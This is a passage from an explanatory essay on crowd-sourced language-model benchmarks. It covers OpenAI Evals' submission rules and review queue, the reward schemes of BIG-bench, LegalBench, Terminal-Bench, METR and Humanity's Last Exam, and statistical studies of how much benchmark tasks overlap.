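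OpenAI wanted each eval to have a consistent theme, with several prompts that all showed the same failure mode, such as failing to reason about the physical world. A person had to be able to do the task, and either GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo had to fail at it. The eval also needed a clear standard for correct behaviour, either a right answer for each question or, for some model-graded evals, an exhaustive rubric. From 10 April, an eval needed at least 15 examples. OpenAI said it hoped this minimum would make contributing easier.

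The contributor also needed the right to use the data and had to include the questions in the repository itself, not just link to a file stored elsewhere.

OpenAI told contributors that an eval "must fail on GPT-4", but GPT-4 could still answer most of the questions correctly. OpenAI would probably reject an eval if GPT-4 scored above 90%, so on a 15-question eval, GPT-4 needed to get only two questions wrong (13 correct answers would be 87%, and 14 would be 93%).

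Most contributors had no access to GPT-4, so they couldn't check whether it failed their questions. OpenAI asked them to try the questions on GPT-3.5 Turbo and ran the GPT-4 test after they submitted. A contributor could therefore spend days on questions that GPT-3.5 Turbo got wrong and then learn that GPT-4 could answer them all. OpenAI also warned that it had too many submissions to accept them all, so an eval could meet every rule and still be rejected.

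OpenAI was looking for cases in which a model does badly "despite being capable of generating a good response". It said that tasks language models cannot do at all would not make good evals, whereas BIG-bench's organisers had wanted problems beyond the models of the time. OpenAI's aim makes sense for a company that wants to fix its product, since it is easier to bring out an ability the model already has than to create a new one.

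However, the rule was hard to apply because a wrong answer looks the same whether the model lacks an ability or has it and fails to use it. To tell the difference, a contributor would have to show that the model succeeds at a similar task, or at the same task with a different prompt. OpenAI didn't ask for this comparison in its form.

### Pull request 1112

hbVLMedia's submission was pull request 1112, and it shows how a reviewer applied these rules. It contained two evals, one called simple_math and one called logic_and_probability. By way of justification, hbVLMedia wrote that ChatGPT failed at a simple problem about cars arriving, a probability question about a car elevator, and the "famous ant arriving problem".

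hbVLMedia left the form incomplete, with no boxes ticked and placeholder text in place of some questions. OpenAI had warned that it would automatically close incomplete requests, but a reviewer, usama-openai, read this one and asked for four changes.

One was that hbVLMedia had added some unnecessary settings files. Another was that the two evals had only three and five examples, below the minimum of 15.

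The reviewer also wanted the model to be able to reason before answering, as in chain-of-thought prompting, whereas hbVLMedia's prompt for the ant problem allowed only a number with no explanation. The reviewer suggested that the model put its final answer in square brackets after its reasoning, with a reference answer such as "[5]". The brackets would also fix a scoring problem, because "[5]" appears only if the model gives 5 as its final answer. With a reference answer of "5", Includes would accept a reply that mentioned 5 anywhere in its working, or even one that ended in 15.

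Allowing the model to reason also changes what the eval measures. With the original prompt, the model could fail because it didn't understand the problem or because it couldn't do a long calculation without writing anything down. The second weakness may be real, but it affects almost any difficult sum, so it reveals little about how well the model understands problems about cars or ants.

The remaining request was about ambiguous questions, and the reviewer gave this puzzle as an example. An ant starts to crawl along a 1-kilometre rubber rope at 1 centimetre per second, while the rope stretches by 1 kilometre every second. Will the ant ever reach the end?

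Surprisingly, it will. The stretching carries the ant forward, so the ant never loses the fraction of the rope it has already covered. After *t* seconds the rope is 1 + *t* kilometres long, and the ant covers 1/(100,000 × (1 + *t*)) of its length per second. This rate keeps falling, but the total fraction covered is ln(1 + *t*)/100,000, where ln is the natural logarithm, and this grows without limit. The ant arrives when ln(1 + *t*) equals 100,000, which takes about 2.8 × 10^43429 seconds, or 8.9 × 10^43421 years.

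hbVLMedia's reference answer was "8.9 10^43421". The number is right, but it answers a different question. The prompt asked whether the ant would reach the end, so the natural answer is "yes", which the scoring code would have marked wrong. The prompt never asked how long the journey would take and never mentioned years. Even a model that guessed what hbVLMedia wanted would probably have failed, because the reference answer has no multiplication sign and the basic classes would not have recognised "8.9 × 10^43421" as the same number.

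If the question had gone into the registry in this form, model after model would have scored zero on it, and that would have looked like strong evidence of a failure. In this case the reviewer read the questions. A low score on a contributed eval is convincing only if somebody has read them.

After hbVLMedia revised the evals, the reviewer wrote that they were in good shape and approved them. Another OpenAI staff member merged them into the registry on 7 June 2023, and hbVLMedia was due to receive access to GPT-4 within days.

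### The limit on custom code

OpenAI accepted only evals that used one of the framework's existing classes. Contributors could write their own scoring code for private use, but OpenAI would not merge it and said only that it might consider doing so in future. Contributors could still submit model-graded evals with their own instructions for the grader, since these are text in a YAML file, not code.

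In 2023, OpenAI presented the restriction as temporary. The repository's front page still had the same notice in May 2025, according to a copy kept by Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software.

OpenAI probably favored data files over new programs because it had many submissions to review and data files were much easier to accept. A reviewer can read 15 questions in a few minutes, but a new program might contain subtle errors or even malicious instructions, and it would run on the computer of everyone who tried the eval.

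Relying on existing classes narrowed the range of tests that outside contributors could add to OpenAI Evals. BIG-bench's Python programs allowed interactive tasks like twenty questions, but Evals contributors could add such a game only if a class already supported it. The same limit applied to tests that change their rules halfway through according to how the model is doing, and to tests that run a model's database query and check the result. Contributors could ask a grader to read the query instead of running it, as spider-sql does, but then they had to accept the grader's mistakes.

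OpenAI had told people not to send interactive tests that needed new code, so if the registry has few interactive tests from the public, that doesn't mean contributors weren't interested in them or that models handled them well.

### The hosted product and its closure

Like the open framework, OpenAI's hosted service used test data, a prompt and a way to score the output. In the example with IT support tickets, a "string check" marked the model's answer correct only if it was identical to the human label. This strict rule was reasonable because the instructions told the model to reply with one of three words.

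OpenAI later added an API that let other programs use the service, so a company could run its tests automatically whenever it changed a prompt. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases Evals API for systematic prompt testing*, the service also worked with other companies' models if they accepted requests in OpenAI's format.

OpenAI announced on 3 June 2026 that it was closing the service. The service became read-only for existing users on 31 October, with the shutdown scheduled for 30 November. OpenAI recommended moving to Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool that runs on the user's own computer. It had bought the company behind Promptfoo in March 2026, according to the reference page *OpenAI Evals*.

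In *Moving from OpenAI Evals to Promptfoo*, OpenAI (2026) explains how to rebuild each eval by hand, with its prompts, test cases and scoring rules. It warns that text-similarity scores may differ in the new tool, and advises users to retest any model-based grader before relying on it. Without this check, a company whose score falls from 85% to 80% in the week it switches tools can't tell whether its product got worse or the new grader is stricter.

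Some users had trouble exporting their tests. In *Deprecation notice* on OpenAI's forum, cboisen reported looking for a button to export an eval in Promptfoo's format but finding only one that downloaded a data file. Another forum member explained that the file probably contained the results of a completed run. Those results can be compared with later scores, but they don't include everything needed to rerun the test.

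A test can also disappear without anyone noticing. Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown*, points out that a test that never ran can be harder to spot than one that failed, especially if a company's automatic release process still approves the release.

### The open repository

People can still download the framework and the registry from the public repository, but to run an eval they need access to a model and have to pay to use it.

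The repository is now rarely updated, though. Snyk's *evals* dates version 3.0.1.post1 of the downloadable package to 1 May 2024, and OpenAI had published no newer version by November 2026. In May 2025, Ecosyste.ms recorded no additions to the repository since the previous December. There was some activity in April 2026, but Enterprise DNA's *OpenAI Evals*, which collects figures from GitHub automatically, showed in mid-November that the last change was 213 days old. It also counted 180 open issues, with a typical wait of two months for a first reply.

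The project has almost stopped gaining contributors. Snyk listed 440 around December 2024, and Star History's *openai/evals* listed 442 on 22 November 2026. The two sites may count differently, but the difference is tiny for nearly two years. Interest in the project continues, since the number of people who had bookmarked it on GitHub rose from about 16,000 in May 2025 to nearly 20,000 in November 2026.

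OpenAI hasn't formally closed the registry to contributions, and in May 2025 the front page still invited people to submit interesting evals. Judging by the figures since then, new contributors will probably face a long wait.

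## Who writes the tasks, and what do they get for it?

BIG-bench and OpenAI Evals each list roughly 450 contributors, but the two groups had different reasons to take part. BIG-bench's contributors, mostly researchers, became authors on a scientific paper. Evals attracted software developers and hobbyists, who in 2023 could get access to GPT-4 by submitting a good eval, at a time when most people couldn't yet use the model.

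### The contributors

BIG-bench had 450 authors for 204 tasks, or just over two per task. This average doesn't show how many people wrote each task, because some authors probably organised the project, reviewed submissions or ran the models, and others may have written several tasks. The count of 132 institutions also gives little information about the authors. It doesn't distinguish a linguist from an engineer at Google, and it leaves out authors' countries and first languages, so it can't show how many of the non-English tasks came from native speakers.

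Even less is known about the people who contributed to Evals. The figure of about 440 contributors covers everyone whose changes OpenAI merged into the repository, including its own staff and people who only corrected the code. Contributors could use a pseudonym, and the questions on OpenAI's submission form were about the eval rather than its author. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a breakdown by country, language or profession.

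In *How do I get started doing evals?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, Sal described using OpenAI's older text and image models in web3 applications, which are online services that use blockchains. Sal had joined the waiting list for GPT-4 and hoped to get access sooner by writing evals. Sal wanted to use GPT-4 to design algorithms for growing crops. Sal was new to testing, and asked whether an eval was basically a database of prompts and how anyone could evaluate a model they had no access to. The post shows that the offer reached people who had never thought of writing a benchmark, though one post can't show what a typical contributor was like.

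OpenAI's team and its collaborators wrote the registry's multi-turn evals, which usually need custom code that OpenAI didn't accept from the public. These evals are useful tests but poor evidence of what crowd-sourcing can produce.

### What authorship and access encourage

Researchers need publications, so authorship is a reward for them. It also gives them a reason to be careful, since their names are on the result. It probably favours clever or unusual tasks too, because researchers get credit for novelty. However, being one of 450 authors brings less credit than being one of three. The incentive also mostly ends when the paper comes out, because correcting an old answer key doesn't earn a second paper.

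GPT-4 access was a less certain reward. OpenAI offered it "for a limited time" to people who contributed high-quality evals, and said it would ignore spam and poor submissions. According to the form hbVLMedia received, only a limited number of contributors would get access. OpenAI didn't mention free use, so successful contributors presumably still had to pay for their requests. The reward became worthless once anyone could buy access to GPT-4.

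A contributor with 15 questions could get the same reward, access to GPT-4, as one with 1,500, so anyone who only wanted access had good reason to write the smallest eval that OpenAI would accept. But the people who most wanted GPT-4 were often trying to build something with it, and they may have known about practical failures that academics would miss.

The pull requests that are easiest to examine suggest that some contributors sent in small, quick evals. hbVLMedia's pull request originally had only eight examples across two evals. Another contributor's eval tested whether the model could name the author of a line of Chinese poetry from the Tang dynasty. The five examples shown to reviewers differed only in the poem and the answer, so someone with an anthology could write dozens of them in an afternoon.

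These two pull requests fit the claim that rewarding contributors with access to GPT-4 favours small submissions, but two is a very small sample. OpenAI also set a low minimum for submissions and refused custom code, so even volunteers with no interest in GPT-4 would probably have sent in short data files.

A better test would compare evals from before and after the offer ended, under the same rules. That would be difficult now. Few new people have contributed since late 2024, as one would expect if contributors had come mainly for access, but OpenAI had almost stopped updating the repository by then.

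### The queue for review

OpenAI soon had more submissions than it could handle. In 2023, a contributor counted 462 open pull requests in *Prompt to review acceptance criteria for openai/evals PRs*, with only a handful getting any feedback. OpenAI has merged work from fewer than 462 people into the repository, although one person can submit several requests.

If a reviewer spent half an hour on each submission, a queue of 462 would take 231 hours, or nearly six weeks of full-time work, not counting new submissions or second rounds of review like hbVLMedia's. A forum member who replied to Sal guessed that the wait would be only a week or two.

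At that point, attracting more contributors would have made the problem worse. What entered the registry also depended partly on which requests the reviewers happened to reach, so they may never have read some of the best evals.

The contributor who counted the queue proposed having GPT-4 do some of the reviewing. Under the draft prompt, GPT-4 would judge whether an eval had a consistent theme, was difficult, had clear right answers and showed careful work. The prompt included an instruction not to criticise the sample size or the diversity of the questions, because GPT-4 would see only about five of them. An automatic reviewer could quickly catch formatting mistakes and vague questions, but it couldn't check whether the full set was large or varied enough to be worth having.

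GPT-4 as a reviewer would also have trouble with wrong answers. The contributor tested the prompt on the Tang poetry eval, where one of the five reference answers is wrong. It attributes a famous line about spring blossom to 韩翊 (Han Yi), but the poet was 韩翃 (Han Hong). The names differ by one similar-looking character, so a model that gave the right name would get no point. A human reviewer who doesn't know Chinese poetry would probably miss this. GPT-4 might miss it too, and is particularly unsuitable as a judge here because the eval is supposed to contain questions that GPT-4 gets wrong.

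Varied tests from the public are difficult to review because the more subjects and languages they cover, the more kinds of expertise the reviewers need. Hiring another software engineer would shorten the queue, but it wouldn't help much in judging a test about Tang poetry.

### Later schemes that offer authorship

*LegalBench*, a benchmark for legal reasoning (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), dealt with this by recruiting experts as contributors. The organisers issued a call for tasks in August 2022 and publicised it through mailing lists and conferences on computational law. They checked submissions for legal correctness and for whether each task was a valid test. Contributors included practising lawyers and legal academics, and they became co-authors of the 40-author paper.

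Experts don't necessarily produce a wide range of tasks, though. LegalBench has 162 tasks, but 44% of them come from two sources, an existing collection of annotated contracts (38 tasks) and a collection of merger agreements (34 tasks). Guha and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark leans towards American law and contracts, which they attribute to how common and commercially important such documents are. Adapting an existing dataset was also much easier than writing 38 new tasks.

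LegalBench still invites contributors to join future papers. It accepts tasks on the law of any country, as long as the text is in English and each task has at least 50 examples. The organisers ask people to get in touch before submitting anything.

Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents that operate a computer through typed commands, awards points to contributors. Under the rules in its *Contributing*, a contributor earns two points for each task the organisers merge and becomes eligible for co-authorship at six. Three merged tasks are enough to qualify, although the project leads make the final decision.

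The points don't depend on difficulty, so a task that takes a month to design earns the same two points as one that takes a day. The organisers therefore have to maintain quality through their entry requirements. They want problems that contributors have personally struggled with, and they reject tasks that resemble existing ones. Every task also needs a working solution and automatic tests. This rules out a request to draw a fractal in a text editor, because many drawings could be acceptable, and questions about today's headlines, because the right answer would change.

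Contributors have to write the task description and the solution themselves. Terminal-Bench's organisers worry that a task written by a coding assistant might be artificially easy for the same kind of model. The problem is newer, and any scheme that rewards people per task now has to deal with it, because AI makes plausible submissions so easy to produce.

Contributors can also earn points by connecting an existing outside dataset to Terminal-Bench. This earns six points, as much as writing three new tasks. It is useful engineering, but some contributors may choose it over writing anything original.

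### Later schemes that pay money

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, paid task writers according to how long a task would take a skilled person. The base rate was $300 per hour, so a task that takes a professional 10 hours would earn its writer about $3,000. METR wanted tasks that would help measure dangerous capabilities, such as an agent's ability to find security flaws in a network or copy itself to a new server.

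Paying by the hour could tempt contributors to pad their tasks, and METR's rules seem designed to prevent this. Time spent waiting for a computer didn't count, and METR could pay less for repeated steps or for parts that nobody had shown to work. It could also pay up to 50% more for tasks that were unique, relevant to a serious threat or easy to run. METR's scheme was unusual in paying directly for variety instead of relying on having many contributors to produce it.

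METR had paid out more than $100,000 by the time it stopped taking submissions. At the base rate, $100,000 pays for tasks that would take a professional about 333 hours in total, or 33 tasks of 10 hours each. These tasks cost far more each than those in BIG-bench or Evals, but a 10-hour task also reveals more about an agent than a question about a line of poetry does.

METR also asked contributors to keep their tasks secret, so that models couldn't learn the answers in training. It told them not to post details on the public web and to turn off chat history if they used ChatGPT. Evals contributors, by contrast, had to publish their questions in a pull request. Payment is a better reward than public credit for secret tasks, because contributors can't show their work to others.

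The bounty had closed to new submissions by 18 November 2024. METR's *Pausing the Bounty* gives no reason, but invites people to suggest ideas or apply for contract work building tasks. Perhaps METR found it easier to work closely with a few people than to check work from many, which would fit OpenAI's experience.

The Inverse Scaling Prize offered prizes of $5,000, $20,000 and $100,000 for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, submitted as datasets in a format similar to BIG-bench's. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the organizers received 99 submissions over two rounds and awarded 11 of the $5,000 prizes. No submission met the criteria for a larger prize.

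They also made it difficult to win by accident. Each submission needed at least 300 examples, 20 times OpenAI's minimum. Contributors had to test their tasks on GPT-3, and the organisers then repeated the tests on models that the contributors couldn't use. A task that exploited a quirk of GPT-3 would probably fail this second test. People who entered the first round received feedback and could improve their work for the second round.

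Humanity's Last Exam offered contributors both money and authorship. Its organisers, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, wanted expert questions that the best models couldn't answer. They offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500 (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author. Nearly 1,000 people from 50 countries contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees.

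To keep review queues short, the organisers made contributors try each question on several leading models before submitting it. The question could go forward only if the models failed. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 reached human reviewers. Most Evals contributors in 2023 couldn't test their questions on GPT-4 in this way.

| Scheme | Reward | Main checks |
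|---|---|---|
| BIG-bench | Authorship | Peer review against ten criteria |
| OpenAI Evals in 2023 | Possible access to GPT-4 | Staff review and a test on GPT-4 |
| LegalBench | Authorship | Review for legal correctness and validity |
| Terminal-Bench | Two points per task, with authorship possible at six | Automatic tests and the organisers' approval |
| METR's bounty | At least $300 per hour of professional work | Trial runs and METR's own assessment |
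| Inverse Scaling Prize | $5,000 to $100,000 | Private models and human checks of the answers |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Authorship, and $500 or $5,000 for the best 550 questions | Tests on leading models and two rounds of expert review |

### Do better rewards produce better tasks?

Nobody seems to have directly tested how the reward affects the tasks people write. To do so, researchers would need to offer similar people different rewards under the same rules and have independent experts judge the results. Comparing existing schemes can't isolate the effect of the reward, because they also differ in subject, size and review.

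Humanity's Last Exam shows that large prizes and expert contributors don't guarantee correct questions. Phan and colleagues told reviewers they needn't fully check a solution if that would take more than five minutes. After further corrections, an audit still found that experts disagreed with an estimated 15.4% of the public answers. In a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions, the figure was about 18%.

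In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) later checked all 2,500 public questions. They accepted 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and couldn't settle the remaining 689. Not all of the revised and unsettled questions had wrong answers, because the researchers also counted problems such as unclear notation, and some of the unsettled questions may be fine. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the corrected version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer was wrong.

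The rule that models must fail probably made these errors more common. Suppose 2% of the 70,000 attempts involved a question with a wrong reference answer. A model that solved one of these would appear to have failed, so nearly all 1,400 would go forward. They would make up about 11% of the 13,000 questions that reached reviewers. Prizes for difficulty add to the problem, because a question with a wrong reference answer looks extremely difficult.

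The Inverse Scaling Prize also rewarded people for finding model failures, but its answers were much more reliable. McKenzie and colleagues had people check samples from the 11 winning tasks, and the checkers agreed with at least 98% of the answers on every task. The questions were easy for humans, so the answers were easy to check. The comparison suggests that, regardless of the prize, reliability depends heavily on how hard the answers are to check.

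Even a reliable task may stop showing the failure its author was paid to find when it is tried on larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested the contest's 11 winning tasks on models of up to 540 billion parameters, larger than any used in the contest. Performance still got worse with size on only four of the tasks.

The most relevant evidence on variety comes from *TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which used software to turn recordings of people working at the command line into 1,530 tasks, instead of asking people to write them. Systems' scores on a manually checked set of 200 correlated only weakly with their scores on Terminal-Bench (0.20, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none). Volunteers who try to think of hard problems may therefore miss much of what people do in ordinary work. But the researchers compared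 only eight models and six agents, so the correlation is imprecise, and it doesn't show which benchmark has the better tasks.

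## How wide a range of failures do the tasks cover?

BIG-bench and OpenAI Evals cover an unusually wide range of topics, but nobody seems to have counted how many different failures they reveal. The number is probably much smaller than the number of tasks. Models that do well on one BIG-bench task tend to do well on others, and a small selection of scores can predict many of the rest. This overlap lets researchers run fewer tests, but it doesn't explain why models fail.

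### Tasks, topics and failure modes

The breadth of a benchmark depends on whether people count its tasks, topics or failure modes. Suppose a benchmark's three tasks are to work out how many coins are left in a jar, who holds a ball after several swaps, and where a chess piece stands after ten moves. The topics differ, but a model that can't keep track of changes would fail all three tasks for the same reason, so together they might reveal only one failure mode.

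Different failures can also produce the same wrong answer. Kearns reproduces a BIG-bench Hard question that lists four penguins aged 7, 5, 9 and 8, adds a fifth aged 12, and asks how many are under 8. The answer is 2. A model that answers 3 may have counted the penguin aged exactly 8 or misread one of the other ages, and the score doesn't distinguish between these failures.

Tasks are the easiest to count, but the total depends on how people divide the material. BIG-bench's arithmetic task, for example, has separate subtasks for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing numbers of different lengths. In the BIG-bench results that Ye and colleagues analysed, 134 tasks contained 313 subtasks. Counting subtasks instead of tasks makes the benchmark look more than twice as broad, though it covers the same topics.

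Failure modes are the hardest to count, because someone has to work out why a model gave a wrong answer and then check the explanation with new questions. OpenAI asked Evals contributors to do part of this work by requiring every eval to have a consistent theme, but it doesn't seem to have published a list of the failure modes the registry covers.

### Topics in BIG-bench

Questions from BIG-bench Hard give a good idea of the range, even though it is only a small part of the benchmark. These are shortened versions of examples that Kearns reproduces:

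| Subject | Question | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Is it "rubber terrible ship" or "terrible rubber ship"? | The second |
| Humour | Which small change makes the band name "whitesnake" funny? | "whitesnape" |
| Dates | If today is Christmas Eve 1937, what was the date 10 days ago? | 14 December 1937 |
| Everyday judgement | A man aims at his neighbour, his hand slips, and the bullet hits the neighbour after bouncing off a rock. Would a typical person say he shot the neighbour intentionally? | No |
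| Keeping track | Alice has a yellow ball, Bob a blue one and Claire a pink one. Claire and Alice swap, then Alice and Bob, then Claire and Bob. Which ball does Bob have? | Yellow |

The correct answer to the question about the shooting is what most people would think, so a model can't calculate it. A model could reason carefully about intention and still be marked wrong.

The full benchmark covers a wider range of subjects. The task names that Ye and colleagues list refer to anachronisms, physics, human organs, the phonetic alphabet, computer algorithms and digits drawn with keyboard characters. Others refer to Russian and Swedish proverbs, the Indian language Kannada, simple ethical questions and social bias. A small team would probably not have thought of all these.

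However, a list of topics can exaggerate the variety of skills tested. A model may fail at proverbs because it doesn't know them, or because it interprets figurative language literally. In the second case, it would probably also fail some of the metaphor tasks, which are listed under a different name. Ye and colleagues also point out that the research community supplied the tasks, so the mix may not resemble what people ordinarily ask models to do.

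### A sample of the Evals registry

The Evals registry has no overall plan of subjects, and some of its contents are very specialised. It includes word puzzles, Tang poetry and tests of physical reasoning. It also has tests of theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what other people believe, and of bluffing and coordination. Typical questions might look like this:

| Kind of eval | Illustrative question | Good answer |
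|---|---|---|
| Word puzzle | Rearrange the letters of "listen" to make a word meaning "quiet". | "silent" |
| Tang poetry | Who wrote the line about bright moonlight in front of the bed? | Li Bai |
| Physical reasoning | A ball is in an open cup. Somebody turns the cup over above a table, then carries it to the kitchen. Where is the ball? | On or near the table |
| Theory of mind | Tom puts his keys in a drawer and leaves. Ana moves them to a bag. Where will Tom look first? | The drawer |
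| Bluffing | Your opponent in a card game claims to have three kings. Do you challenge the claim? | Depends on the cards and the opponent |
| Coordination | Pick one word from a list. Another copy of the model has the same list and must pick the same word, but you can't communicate. | Whatever the other copy picks |

These evals probably reveal more varied failures than six ordinary quizzes would. The poetry question mostly tests memory. The word puzzle is hard partly because a model processes text as tokens, which often contain several letters, so it may not have direct access to the spelling. The question about Tom's keys requires the model to separate what is true from what Tom believes.

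Tasks that test bluffing or coordination don't have fixed answer keys, because success depends on another player. Their results are also harder to interpret. A model might lose at cards because it misjudges the odds, reveals its hand, or faces a very good opponent.

A specialised eval can be valuable even if it reveals only one new failure mode. But 20 evals on identifying a poem's author, each covering a different period of literature, would add 20 entries to the registry and perhaps reveal no new failure mode beyond gaps in memory.

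### How much do BIG-bench scores overlap?

Ye and colleagues' attempt to predict BIG-bench scores also tests how much the tasks overlap. If every task tested something different, a model's scores on some tasks would be little help in predicting its scores on others.

The prediction study's 56,143 results exclude all tasks written as programs, subtasks with fewer than 100 examples, and subtasks on which every model scored zero. This filtering was sensible for studying prediction, but it removed the interactive tasks and the most complete failures, so the findings may not apply to either.

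Their neural network explained more than 95% of the variation in scores when they held back results at random, and 86% in a harder test that simulated having scores on only some tasks for a new model family. Always guessing the average score would explain 0%.

These percentages overstate the overlap, because some tasks are easier than others. Ye and colleagues also tried a basic predictor that adjusted the average score once for the model and once for the task. It explained 71% of the variation in the random test and 62% in the harder one. Much of the network's success therefore came from differences in how strong the models were overall and how easy the tasks were.

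A stricter measure is how well the network predicted differences between results on the same task. In the harder test, the average correlation between predicted and actual scores within a task was 0.62, where 1 would be perfect. So the tasks overlap, but each also has some variation that the others don't predict.

The network's predictions were much less accurate for a model larger than any it had been trained on in the same family. It explained 70% of the variation for the largest GPT-3 model but only 15% for the largest PaLM model. Overlap among existing models' scores was a poor predictor of which failures a much larger model would overcome.

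### Smaller sets that predict the rest

Ye and colleagues found a set of eight subtasks that was as informative as the 24 they used to represent BIG-bench Hard. They tried 5,000 random sets and kept the best. Even randomly chosen sets of 16 were as informative as those 24.

The eight came from several areas, including four-digit multiplication, following a chess game, school mathematics, physics, and putting verbs into the past tense. When the researchers instead grouped similar subtasks and took one from each group, the resulting sets were about as good as or better than those from the random search. This suggests that variety is useful and that the benchmark contains many near-duplicates.

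BIG-bench Hard can also rank models wrongly overall. When the researchers used it to estimate the remaining scores, a BIG-G model with 2 billion parameters appeared better than a version of GPT-3, winning 20% of comparisons and losing 10%. In the full results, the GPT-3 model won 30% and lost 14%. A more representative set of 24 subtasks correctly ranked GPT-3 higher.

BIG-bench Hard was designed to collect difficult tasks, not representative ones, so this isn't a flaw in it. It does mean that anyone looking for new failures should be careful about using a set that predicts averages well. A rare failure that appears in only one task barely affects the average, so a search for the most predictive set could easily leave that task out.

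### Why similar scores don't imply a common cause

Suppose three models of increasing size score 20%, 50% and 80% on long division, and 30%, 60% and 90% on irregular verbs. The scores are perfectly correlated, so a model's division score predicts its verb score. But the small models might fail at division because they lose track of digits, and at verbs because they have rarely seen the unusual ones. Larger models could be better at both simply because developers trained them on more text.

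One way to test whether failures share a cause is to change something that should affect that cause. Giving the models a calculator would raise the division scores but not the verb scores, which would show that the division failures had at least partly a separate cause. If training models to track changes better improved their scores for coins, balls and chess together, that would be evidence of a shared weakness. Ye and colleagues analysed existing results and didn't run such experiments.

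A low correlation doesn't prove that the failures have different causes either. If nearly all the models are guessing on one task, their scores on it differ mostly by luck and won't correlate with their scores on other tasks, even if the same weakness causes failures on those tasks too.

Kearns tried to separate the effect of model size from other sources of similarity between tasks, using 4,395 openly available models and 19 BIG-bench Hard tasks. Scores on two tasks had an average correlation of 0.64. The correlation was as high as 0.93 for the penguin table and a task about coloured objects, which both involve looking up details in a list, but only 0.11 for judging statements about sport and working out who is lying. Allowing for the number of parameters in each model lowered the average to 0.48, so size explains only some of the overlap. The rest could reflect shared skills, or other differences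 between models such as the quality of their training data.

### One general ability or several?

Researchers often summarise overlapping scores with factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few hidden quantities, or factors, that could explain why the scores are correlated. Psychologists developed it to study human abilities. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies it to language models, but cautions that the analogy with people is mathematical rather than cognitive.

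Several recent studies have found one dominant factor behind differences in models' benchmark scores. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), it accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on 10 popular benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% in a similar analysis of 19 models and five benchmarks. If these results apply more widely, adding another benchmark of a familiar type may reveal little new.

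But the size of the dominant factor depends on which tests researchers include. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of academic knowledge that was not one of the five tests. This correlation may be imprecise, because some of the study's correlations use as few as five models.

A dominant factor can also hide cases where models that fail less on one benchmark fail more on another. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a single general factor, but some benchmark scores were still correlated after accounting for it. Models that did better than their general ability predicted on HellaSwag, which tests common sense, tended to do worse than predicted on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite popular misconceptions.

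Kearns's results show how much the answer can depend on the statistical model. A standard analysis of the BIG-bench Hard scores found one factor that explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Kearns considers it mostly a stand-in for model size. A second analysis included size and assumed scores rise along an S-shaped curve. It found three main factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14%. One was strongest on counting and simple rules, another on sarcasm and everyday causes, and the third on keeping track of several steps.

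But the evidence that size created the dominant factor is weaker than Kearns suggests. Size explained less than half of the differences between models on that factor. When Kearns assumed the S-shaped curve but left size out, the variation split in almost the same way, into 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor therefore seems to have broken up because of the change of curve rather than the inclusion of size.

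The three factors are patterns in total scores. Two models can have the same total after getting different questions wrong, so three factors don't necessarily mean three failure modes. The studies suggest that BIG-bench Hard measures fewer separate things than its 19 or 23 tasks might imply, but they can't show exactly how many.

### Do benchmarks measure what they claim to?

A task's title is also weak evidence of which failure the task reveals. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends checking, as psychologists do, that scores correlate between tests of related abilities but not between tests of unrelated ones. If models that do well on one sarcasm test do badly on another, at least one of the tests may be measuring something else.

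*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applied these checks to 56 benchmarks. According to a summary in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often agreed only weakly. The checks on unrelated concepts are harder to interpret because the analysis didn't control for general ability, which could make unrelated tests correlate.

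*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* also discusses earlier evidence that scores on many safety benchmarks closely track general ability. A developer could therefore report that a new model is safer when it is mainly better at answering questions.

These problems are common. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence that the test measured what it was meant to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About a fifth required answers in a particular format, which can make a model fail for reasons unrelated to the subject being tested.

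A benchmark's questions can also cover less than its title suggests. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A good score therefore doesn't show that a model can handle large numbers. Many BIG-bench and Evals tasks probably have similar limits, since their authors usually wrote whatever questions they could think of instead of sampling from a defined set.

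### A contest for one pattern of failure

BIG-bench accepted almost any difficult task, while the Inverse Scaling Prize sought only tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. McKenzie and colleagues note that BIG-bench contains some of these tasks, but that its organisers didn't ask for them or discuss why larger models do worse on them.

The contest ran from June to October 2022. Only "over 80" of the 99 submissions were unique, according to the organisers' announcement, *Inverse Scaling Prize*. McKenzie and colleagues then sorted the 11 winners by the most likely cause of the failure:

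| Proposed cause | Winning tasks | Example | Tempting mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised text overrides the prompt | 4 | Copy a sentence exactly, including the misspelling "prios" | Correcting it to "priors" |
| The model imitates human errors | 1 | If John has a pet, it is a dog. John has no dog. Does it follow that he has no pet? | "No" |
| The model does an easier, similar task | 4 | Is a beagle *not* a type of dog, or *not* a type of pigeon? | "Dog" |
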